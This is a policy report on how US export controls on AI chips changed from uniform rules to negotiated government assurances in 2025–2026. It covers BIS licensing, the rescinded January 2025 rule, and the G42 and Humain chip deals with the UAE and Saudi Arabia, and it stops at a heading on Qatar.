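# From Uniform Rules to Negotiated Assurances in US AI Chip Exports, 2025–2026

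## How the United States licenses AI chip exports, and what changed in May 2025

The United States restricts exports of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. Sellers need a license from the US Commerce Department to ship these chips to certain countries or buyers, and the license often comes with conditions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, first targeted AI chips in October 2022 to keep them from China's military and intelligence services. It widened the controls in October 2023. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published a much broader regulation that would have put the whole world under one tiered licensing system.

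That system never operated. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it. Over the next eighteen months the administration settled access to large numbers of chips country by country, in return for promises about security and often for investment. BIS partly restored general rules in November 2026, when it repealed most of the January 2025 rule and added new license requirements.

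A published regulation applies the same rules to every buyer in a class, and anyone can read it. A negotiated arrangement can fit one country's circumstances, but outsiders may never see its terms. It is harder to determine whether such an arrangement also protects the chips better. That depends a good deal on the ordinary licensing system, which gives the US government bargaining power.

### How the controls work

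A chip's legal treatment starts with its classification. The most capable AI chips fall under heading 3A090.a of the export regulations. Computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090.a, and a set of related ".z" entries covers other equipment with the same chips inside. BIS measures performance by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. As set out in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the January 2025 rule, a chip belongs in 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it packs that performance into a small enough area of silicon. The second criterion makes it harder to escape the control by selling several small chips in place of a large one. Nvidia's H100, the usual point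 of comparison, does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan. US export regulations still cover them under a foreign direct product rule, which applies to items made abroad using specified US technology, software or equipment. The controls continue to apply after a chip's first sale. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport", and handing it to a new user within the same country is a "transfer". Either can require its own license.

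Whether a shipment needs a license depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Under the October 2023 rules, a seller needed a license to send an H100 to the United Arab Emirates, even if the buyer was an American company building its own data center there, because the requirement applied to the destination. A seller also needed a license to send the chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary almost anywhere, because that requirement applied to the end user. A seller who knew that an item would go into a Chinese supercomputer needed a license because of the end use.

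Exports that require a license can go ahead if BIS approves them. It reviews each application together with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and publishes in advance how it will treat each class of cases. The policy may be a presumption of approval, under which the government needs a reason to refuse, a presumption of denial, under which an application will probably be refused, or case-by-case review, which falls between the two. Some shipments need no individual license because they qualify for an exception for low-risk transactions or because the recipient has "validated end user" status, a form of advance approval that BIS opened to foreign data centers in October 2024 in return for security commitments.

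An approved license covers only the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described. BIS's licensing regulation, *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, also makes the applicant responsible for telling the other parties on the license, such as the final user of the chips, about any conditions that apply to them. BIS relies on the applicant's statements when it grants the license, so the system depends heavily on accurate applications and on exporters passing on the conditions.

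According to BIS's *Penalties* page, a criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar a violator from taking part in US exports. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and still applied in 2026 because the White House budget office made no inflation adjustment that year, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. For large chip orders, the transaction value sets the limit, so a company that illegally shipped $100 million of servers would face a civil fine of up to $200 million. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes David Peters, a BIS enforcement official, on a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing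 equipment. Peters described the settlement as a statutory maximum, which implies illegal sales of about $126 million, but he argued that the maximum fines are too low.

### Which countries needed a license under the October 2023 rules

US export regulations sort countries into lettered groups, and the October 2023 rules applied these existing groups to AI chips. BIS (2023) required a license for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless the country also appeared in A:5 or A:6, two groups of closer partners. D:1 covers countries of national security concern, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, including the Gulf states.

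The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia needed licenses because they were on a missile list that long predates the AI boom. Israel is on the same list but was exempt because it is also in A:6. India, Malaysia and Singapore are in none of the three D groups, so a company in any of them could buy H100s by the thousand without a license, unless its parent company was in China or another D:5 country.

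The map does not rank countries by the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of exported chips to a buyer or country that was not allowed to have them. Under the 2023 rules, exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no license. Three years later, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, listed both among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

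The review policy separated the Gulf from China much more sharply than the license requirement did. BIS adopted a presumption of approval for D:1 and D:4 destinations outside the arms-embargo list, and a presumption of denial for China, Macau and the other D:5 countries. It also added the headquarters test, which took effect on November 17, 2023 and prevented a company from avoiding the controls by taking delivery elsewhere if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

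### The January 2025 rule

The January 2025 rule replaced this patchwork with a worldwide license requirement for the most capable chips. It also created the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that a trained AI model consists of, for unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies from 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could keep buying chips without a license if they certified that they would follow rules on resale and remote use. The presumption of denial stayed in place for China, the other D:5 countries and Macau. All other countries, including India, Malaysia, the Gulf states, Switzerland and Poland, went into a large middle group.

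In that middle group, one buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Data center operators that met BIS's security standards could apply for validated status and install up to the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). American cloud companies with the global version of that status could put up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one country in the group, but had to keep at least half of it in the United States. All remaining buyers in a country shared a national allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to 50,000 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. BIS would presume approval up to that total and refuse applications beyond it. A government could as much as double its country's allowance, to about 100,000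 chips, by giving the United States suitable security assurances.

The January 2025 rule also left some terms to negotiation, within tight limits. It set the largest benefit a country could receive, and BIS committed to listing in the regulations each country that earned it. The rule was much less specific about what a government had to promise in return. It refers to a commitment to protect the chips "consistent with U.S. national security interests", while the White House described arrangements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. Companies could also start the process, since an applicant that wanted to exceed a national cap was to give BIS the names of foreign officials with whom the agency might open talks.

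### The announcement of May 13, 2025

On May 7, 2025, a BIS spokesperson called the AI Diffusion Rule overly complex and bureaucratic and promised to replace it with a "much simpler rule". Export Compliance Daily reported the statement that day in *US Preparing to Rescind, Replace AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*. BIS formally announced the rescission on May 13 in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The agency said it would publish a regulation formalizing the repeal and issue a replacement "in the future", but it set no date and did not promise that the new rule would be simpler.

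BIS gave two main reasons. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation by loading companies with new requirements, and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The diplomatic complaint fits countries such as India and Malaysia, where companies would have gone from buying freely to sharing a national cap. It fits the Gulf states less well, because they already needed licenses and the January 2025 rule would have made small orders easier. A university in Abu Dhabi that wanted 200 H100s, for example, would no longer have had to apply for a license. But a cap of 50,000 chips, or even 100,000, would have been an obstacle to the very large data centers that Gulf governments wanted.

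The announcement had a modest legal effect. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, instructed enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, but its text stayed in the regulations until its formal repeal in November 2026. For those eighteen months, an exporter who looked up the law would find a worldwide license requirement, and had to know about a press release to learn that BIS was not enforcing most of it. Before the repeal, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had not completed the notice to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required, as Baker McKenzie (2026) reported.

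BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day, listed in the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One dealt with Chinese-designed AI chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models. It warned companies about General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Another listed red flags for diversion and recommended that exporters carry out certain checks on customers.

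The remaining document, a policy statement on training AI models, went furthest. It covered the use of American chips to train models for companies from China or other D:5 countries when the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Foreign firms that did such work could be added to the Entity List, the US blacklist of foreign organizations that need a license for American goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* points out that this could happen even without an export violation. The statement created no new license requirement, however, and data center operators had to guess how much work for a Chinese customer would be too much.

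### What BIS still enforced

BIS stopped enforcing only what was new in the January 2025 rule, so the older license requirements for AI chip exports to D:1, D:4 and D:5 destinations still applied. Exports to a Saudi or Emirati buyer needed a license in June 2025, just as they had in June 2024.

The rules for Chinese-owned companies outside China were less clear. The 2023 headquarters test was originally in section 744.23 of the regulations, among the controls on end users. The January 2025 rule moved the part covering the most capable chips to section 742.6 and made it part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, it was no longer obvious whether the headquarters test still applied to those chips. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, traced the confusion to the move between sections. If the test had lapsed, a Chinese company's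 subsidiary in Malaysia could have bought the most capable American chips without a license.

BIS took a year to confirm that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. It did so in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, 2026, after receiving questions about it. Sellers needed a license to supply the chips to any company that was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was, wherever outside the United States the chips were going. BIS reasoned that the requirement predated the January 2025 rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also applied to servers and other equipment containing the chips.

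Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* warns that BIS can enforce this requirement on a strict liability basis, meaning that it can penalize an exporter without proving that the exporter knew of the violation. BIS was more lenient about chips already in place, telling "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise followed the regulations that they could keep using and servicing their equipment until further notice. It did not define "bona fide" operators, and Baker McKenzie thought that the term could cover several of the different businesses involved in running one data center.

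The table below compares what a seller would have needed in order to ship 5,000 H100s to six buyers. It excludes validated end users and other special approvals.

| Buyer | October 2023 rules | January 2025 rule (never enforced) | After May 13, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No license | No license, with a certification | No license |
| Indian company in India | No license | License, within the national cap | No license |
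| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No license | License, within the national cap | No license until November 2026 |
| Emirati company in the UAE | License, presumption of approval | License, within the national cap | License |
| Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia | License | License, presumption of denial | License, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 |
| Chinese company in China | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial | License |

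The controls in every column had the same large gap. They governed who received a chip, but for most purposes they did not cover who used it remotely. BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could therefore buy 5,000 H100s without a license and rent them to a customer in Beijing. The May 2025 policy statement put some of that business at risk, but BIS did not add a license requirement aimed at it until November 2026.

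Some smaller provisions of the January 2025 rule had written earlier BIS guidance into the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity about whether those provisions were still valid. Compared with the complicated January rule, exporters faced a simpler situation in most countries, but a more confusing one where Chinese ownership or an unusual product was involved.

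The last column of the table also shows that the United States could bargain with the Emirates by withholding licenses, but not with India, because chip exports to India did not require a license.

### Assurances, license conditions and uniform rules

In this report, an assurance is a commitment by a foreign government to the US government to guard exported chips and control their use. People in the field sometimes use the word for any security promise that comes with a chip sale. That broader use makes it unclear who made the promise, and therefore what the United States can do if someone breaks it.

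A license condition is a duty written into an individual license that binds the companies named in it. BIS might require a data center operator to report its chip inventory or refuse certain customers, and it can impose stricter conditions on some buyers than on others. A company that breaks a condition faces the penalties described above. Outsiders usually cannot read these conditions. When a commenter asked for fuller licensing data in 2023, BIS replied that a statute generally requires it to withhold certain information unless releasing it serves the national interest.

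A uniform rule is a published regulation that sets the same conditions for every buyer in a stated class. Those conditions can be detailed. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China, including Nvidia's H200. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists independent testing in the United States among the requirements. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips remotely. These terms are demanding, though they may or may not be strict enough, and any exporter, legislator or journalist can look them up.

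The remedy for a breached assurance is political, because BIS cannot fine the government of Saudi Arabia. The United States can refuse the next license, suspend existing ones or let the wider relationship suffer. Cutting off a country's supply of chips would hurt far more than a fine of twice the value of one shipment. But officials have to be willing to do it despite the quarrel with a partner and the lost sales for American companies, so the threat may not be very credible for small violations. Unlike a license condition, an assurance can also commit a government to change its own laws, police its own ports or let American inspectors in.

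In practice the forms overlap. BIS can turn a government's promise into conditions on the licenses of the companies involved, which makes both kinds of remedy available. The January 2025 rule combined an assurance with a uniform rule, since a country got a higher published allowance if its government gave an assurance. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, the published allowances stopped applying. Governments that negotiated after May 2025 therefore had no official figure for how many chips their promises would secure, and US negotiators had no official limit to cite.

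Negotiated security terms for AI chips predate 2025. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. American officials had worried about G42's ties to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Because the Emirates are in D:4, Microsoft needed licenses to ship advanced chips there, which gave those officials influence over the deal. Microsoft's announcement described a binding agreement, the first of its kind, that gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. The New York Times reported at the time that the security terms resulted from detailed talks with the US government, and that G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

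Microsoft describes the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement as an agreement between itself and G42, developed in close consultation with Washington and Abu Dhabi, though some accounts treat it as a deal between the two governments. Under the definitions used here, it is a set of company commitments backed by both governments, not an assurance in the strict sense. It is still a precedent, because the need for a license gave American officials leverage over a foreign buyer, and the buyer changed its suppliers under the agreement to satisfy them. Neither company published the agreement's text.

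## The agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, step by step

A negotiated chip deal usually begins with a political framework between two governments, in which the foreign government promises to protect American technology. An exporter then applies for a license to supply a named buyer, and BIS attaches conditions to any license it grants. The chips arrive in batches, and American officials monitor how the buyer uses them.

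The first announced delivery to the United Arab Emirates came about a year after the framework. Two months later, the United States stopped requiring licenses for chips going to G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the center of the deal. Saudi Arabia received its first large approval the same week it signed a framework, but its buyers still need licenses.

### The framework of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, two days after BIS announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule, President Trump and the Emirati government completed an AI agreement in Abu Dhabi. The public account, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. It describes a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership" in which the two countries will work together on technology and protect it through "a set of joint commitments". The United States agreed to support a one-gigawatt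 data center, part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would meet US security standards. The two governments agreed to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the agreement and monitor progress. The account does not list the joint commitments, identify the security standards or give a number of chips.

The White House was a little more specific about the Emirati side. It said the Emirates would further align their national security regulations with American ones, including strong protections against the diversion of American technology, according to a statement quoted in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story on KSL. It also said the Emirates had committed to invest in American data centers. The security promises are assurances in the strict sense, because one government made them to another, but they are very general. The White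 House did not name an Emirati law that would change or set a deadline.

Changes in local law could still matter a good deal. If a company in Dubai resells American servers to a buyer in Hong Kong without a license, it breaks US law, but American investigators cannot simply search its warehouse. Emirati customs officers can, if Emirati law also forbids the sale. Hussain (2026) points out in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a policy report for the New Lines Institute, that the Emirates already had the Gulf's only export control system for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The promise to align regulations therefore had some existing law to build on.

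American officials had reasons to ask for it. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud operate in the Emirates, as KSL notes, and in February 2025 a source told Reuters that organized smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

The official record in May 2025 contained the Emirati promises and a plan for a data center, but neither the White House nor the Commerce Department mentioned the additional chips the Emirates would presumably get in return. The number of chips came only from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the country could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. Hussain describes this as a preliminary agreement that might be extended to 2030.

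### The Regulated Technology Environment

The Emirati ambassador in Washington gave the fullest early description of the security terms on May 28, 2025. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) described a "Regulated Technology Environment" for approved Emirati organizations that acquire controlled American technology. These organizations would follow extensive physical security and cybersecurity procedures and undergo regular audits and validation by third parties. Both governments would actively oversee the system.

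These measures address different ways of losing control of chips. Guards, locked rooms and equipment inventories make it harder to carry servers away, while cybersecurity makes it harder for an intruder to use the chips over a network or copy the AI models stored on them. An auditor can compare an operator's records with the machines in the building and the customers using them. Outside validation helps because an operator has an interest in passing its own inspection. But Al Otaiba did not say who the validators were, how often audits would take place, or what would happen to an operator that failed one.

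Al Otaiba compared the arrangement to the Emirates' civilian nuclear program, run in cooperation with the United States. The 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement was published and went before Congress, and international inspectors check Emirati nuclear facilities. But the Regulated Technology Environment has no published rulebook or international inspectorate.

American and Emirati officials met in March 2026 to discuss the partnership. *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, a Middle East AI News summary of a State Department account of the meeting, reports that G42 was building its environment to security requirements that the two sides had agreed. These included SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that American federal agencies use. The catalog covers building entry, user accounts, equipment inventories, the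 response to break-ins and other matters. An organization selects controls according to how much harm a breach would do, so a reference to the catalog does not reveal how strict G42's rules are. The catalog is also a general standard for information systems, so G42 would need separate rules about which customers to turn away.

Both governments called the environment a "gold standard" at that meeting. The American side also acknowledged G42's progress in building it, which suggests the work was not finished. The two governments had negotiated the arrangement themselves, and they did not release audit results to support their praise.

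G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes it as a pilot that gives American partners a live view of the American AI chips in the country. It is supposed to track every workload cryptographically, down to the individual tokens (small pieces of text) that an AI model processes. It would also check continuously that only authorized users have access.

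If the system works as described, it would help control remote access, which ordinary chip controls largely did not restrict until November 2026. It would be less useful against a customer with a false identity. A Chinese company renting computing power through a front company in Dubai could look like an authorized user unless G42 had investigated who owned the front company. If someone removed a chip from the data center, the system might show that it was missing but probably not where it had gone.

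It is also unclear whether G42 has to keep the system running. The UAE Embassy quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcoming the system and calling it "a voluntary framework". G42 could presumably abandon a voluntary system without breaking any rule, unless BIS had separately made it a license condition.

The Commerce Department has confirmed the general subjects of the security terms. In November 2026, it said in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) that the Qatar deal, like earlier ones in the region, had rigorous security requirements. It mentioned rules on physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, in which an operator verifies its customers' identities. This broadly matches what Al Otaiba described eighteen months earlier, although the requirements remain unpublished.

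### The licenses and the approval of November 19, 2025

The framework did not authorize any shipments. The Emirates were still in Country Group D:4, so exporters had to apply for licenses and name the companies that would receive and use the chips. Progress was slow at first. Hussain cites a Wall Street Journal report of July 16, 2025, that national security concerns had delayed the deal.

Microsoft got permission before G42 did. It said in November 2025 that the Commerce Department had granted it licenses in September to ship the Emirates GB300s with the combined computing power of 60,400 of Nvidia's much older A100 chips. Microsoft had already shipped chips there under licenses from the Biden administration. It was also an easier case than G42 because it was an American company and would operate the equipment itself.

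G42 was not approved to buy chips until November 19, 2025, 188 days after the framework. That day the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor their compliance.

The department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". BIS may have already settled the conditions and been explaining them to the companies, or the department may have approved a quantity before BIS finished working out the conditions. In the second case, the approval was less final than it sounded, because BIS could still have held up shipments until it was satisfied.

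The announcement also left out who held the licenses and how many there were. A license normally goes to the exporter, such as Nvidia or a server manufacturer, and names the buyer as a recipient. G42's purchases could therefore be spread over several licenses held by different suppliers, and BIS would be responsible for tracking the total.

Emirati officials presented the approval as a turning point. Al Otaiba said it followed "sustained engagement between both governments", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. G42 called it a transition from planning to deployment. The first announced delivery was still about six months away.

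### How much of the reported total this covered

The limit of 35,000 GB300s is an official figure. If the Emirates may import 500,000 advanced chips a year, as Reuters' unnamed sources said, then G42's approval covered 7% of one year's total. Middle East AI News also repeats reports that G42 would receive 20% of the annual total, or 100,000 chips, in which case the approval covered 35% of G42's share for one year. The official announcements of May and November 2025 did not include either the 500,000 or the 20% figure, so the 7% and 35% estimates are only as reliable as the anonymous reports.

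It also isn't entirely clear what counts as one chip. The limit refers to computing power, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explains, so a buyer could presumably buy a different number of other chips under it. Nvidia uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two graphics processors (GPUs) with a central processor, but many people use it for a single GPU. The Commerce Department did not specify which it meant. If it meant the module, G42 could have bought 70,000 GPUs.

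Electricity use gives a rough idea of the scale. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports a Saudi project with about 27,000 GPUs, which works out to roughly 3.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 35,000 GPUs would need about 109 megawatts. That is a little over half of the 200 megawatts that Al Otaiba expected the Abu Dhabi campus to have in 2026, and about 2% of the full five gigawatts.

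The whole campus would hold around 1.6 million GPUs, so deliveries of 500,000 a year would fill it in a little over three years. This suggests that the reported figure is plausible but doesn't confirm it. A campus of that size would need far more chips than the United States approved for G42 in November 2025.

### The working group and the first deliveries

Under the framework, the two governments were to set up their working group, which was supposed to monitor the agreement, by June 14, 2025. The group held its first interagency meeting on March 26, 2026, 315 days after the framework and four months after the most important approval, the one for G42. The governments may have formed the group earlier, and officials were clearly negotiating in the meantime.

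Helberg led the meeting with Mohamed Al Suwaidi, the Emirati investment minister. Middle East AI News lists officials from the Departments of State, Commerce, Energy, War and Treasury among the participants, along with representatives of Emirati companies. They discussed export controls, the screening of foreign investments and ways to make licensing more predictable. The Emirates repeated their investment pledge. The United States called its commitments "ironclad". These included continued access to American AI chips for the Emirates, as long as they could demonstrate compliance with the security terms.

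That last promise went beyond the public account of May 2025, which did not mention chip access. It also slightly weakened American leverage, because withholding chips is more awkward once the United States has publicly promised to keep supplying them. Much depends on what the two sides accept as proof of compliance, which they did not explain.

In May 2026 Al Otaiba confirmed that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the Emirates and that more were on the way. The UAE Embassy's report of his statement does not give the size of the batch or name the recipient. Microsoft already had advanced Nvidia chips in the country, so "first" presumably refers to chips delivered under the new partnership, and G42 is the most likely recipient. The statement is good evidence that deliveries had begun, but it does not establish how much of the 35,000 limit G42 had used.

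The timetable for the campus is also uncertain. In a 2025 statement, Al Otaiba anticipated 200 megawatts in 2026, but the embassy later wrote of 500 megawatts coming online that year. The higher figure may include parts of the campus outside Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start operating by year-end.

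### The conflict with Iran and the rule of July 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026. The Emirates obtained much better terms after the fighting, even though it could have made American officials more cautious about sending valuable chips to the Gulf.

On July 10, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from Group D:4 to A:5, a group of closer partners. The move recognized the Emirates' support for American security interests, "including Operation Epic Fury", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Freifeld's Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026), identifies that operation as the strikes on Iran. The Wall Street Journal also connected the decision to Emirati help in the military campaign, according to *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки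 передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), an account of the Journal's story by the Russian technology site ServerNews.

Under BIS's enforcement policy at the time, the move to A:5 would have ended the license requirement for nearly every chip buyer in the country. BIS kept the requirement in place and made exceptions for a list of approved organizations. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the full list:

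- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42, its cloud computing business
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries

Chips can go to the Emirates without a license only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. Sales to other buyers still need a license, although BIS said it would look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is also named in conflict-of-interest allegations about the deal.

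The rule does not limit how many chips the approved organizations can buy. G42 received permission for 35,000 GB300s in November 2025, and 233 days later the published rules no longer limited its new purchases.

BIS also gave up one of its main tools for enforcing security terms, license conditions, because G42 no longer needs a license. The conditions on G42's earlier licenses should still apply to the chips it bought under them. For new chips, G42's entry on the list doesn't include the Regulated Technology Environment or any other security duty, though an unpublished agreement may well do so. BIS's most obvious public remedy would be to take G42 off the list.

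G42 will lose its place automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. BIS explained that G42 and Core42 would have to apply again if they had not "become U.S. companies" by that date. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean setting up a holding company in Delaware, which G42 could do easily, or handing control of the company to American owners, which would be a far greater concession for Abu Dhabi. The deadline gives the United States some leverage, but outsiders can't tell what G42 has to do to meet it.

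Other companies can ask to join the list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which help review ordinary license applications, have no stated role.

The approved organizations are still subject to end-use and end-user controls, which apply regardless of country. These controls became more important in November 2026, when BIS started requiring licenses for chips going to data centers that remotely supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster describes the requirement as an end-use control, so it probably applies to G42 even though G42 is on the approved list. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under US export controls.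 The Emirates could therefore lose the favorable status they now have if they tolerate evasion.

Some of the reasons BIS gave for the July upgrade concern export security. It called the Emirates a regional leader in export controls and noted that BIS has an export control officer presence there and works closely with local authorities. However, the rule includes no figures on inspections, audits or violations. As far as the public record shows, military cooperation was at least as important to the decision as G42's performance in guarding its chips.

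There is less evidence about how the conflict affected deliveries. The first batch arrived after the strikes began, so the fighting did not stop shipments altogether. Combs (2026) reports in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict* that Ruth Berry of Nvidia said in October 2026 that the company's plans for AI in the region had not changed. But Nvidia wants to reassure its customers, and a project can fall months behind without any change of plan. Neither government has published a delivery schedule that would reveal a delay.

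### Saudi Arabia and Humain

Saudi Arabia's main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. During Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington in November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a strategic AI partnership, and the Commerce Department approved Humain's purchases. The National reported that the partnership was to include supplies of advanced semiconductors, whereas the public account of the Emirati framework did not mention chip supplies.

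The talks probably began well before that week, since Trump had also visited Riyadh in May. But the two governments announced the political framework and the approval at nearly the same time, whereas in the Emirates the framework had come long before the approval. Outsiders had no chance to see whether Saudi Arabia was keeping its promises before the United States approved the chips.

The Commerce Department gave Humain the same limit as G42 and described the conditions in the same words. It did not announce a Saudi version of the Regulated Technology Environment or a joint working group. Humain may have to meet very similar standards, but less information about them is public than about G42's.

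On the day its approval came through, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centers in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The approval would cover about 6% of them, although any chips that stay in the United States do not need an export license. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center that xAI would develop with Humain (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). At 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, that project alone would need about 160,000 GPUs.

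AI chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, were operating in Saudi Arabia by August 31, 2026, 285 days after the approval. According to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), the companies announced that the systems were serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". AMD's chips may count toward the limit of 35,000 GB300 equivalents, but the companies did not disclose how many they had installed. Rules on remote access matter in Saudi Arabia because the systems reportedly serve customers abroad.

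In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced the project, with about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts of capacity. They planned to start installing Blackwell Ultra chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026, followed by the newer Vera Rubin systems in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts. The project would take up 77% of Humain's limit if each GPU counted as one GB300, but the real share would be higher because the Rubin chips are more powerful.

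The table compares the two countries' progress.

| Step | United Arab Emirates (G42) | Saudi Arabia (Humain) |
|---|---|---|
| Political framework | May 15, 2025 | November 2025 |
| Approval for up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | November 19, 2025 | November 19, 2025 |
| First public report of new chips | May 2026: first Nvidia batch delivered, recipient not named | August 31, 2026: AMD systems in operation |
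| License requirement after July 10, 2026 | None until April 6, 2027, unless a control on end use or end user applies | License required |

Saudi Arabia remained in Country Group D:4 when the Emirates were upgraded in July 2026, and the November 2026 rule restored the formal license requirement for that group. The United States can therefore still attach new conditions to each of Humain's purchases and refuse further licenses if Humain breaks them. This may change, since Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be a template for other Gulf countries.

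The political frameworks may also make the deals more durable. In November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left the job, Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals rested on agreements between governments and were unlikely to be at risk. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its Gulf contracts and thought it would probably pay more attention to compliance, including checks on how customers use its chips.

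### Qatar's deal of November 2026

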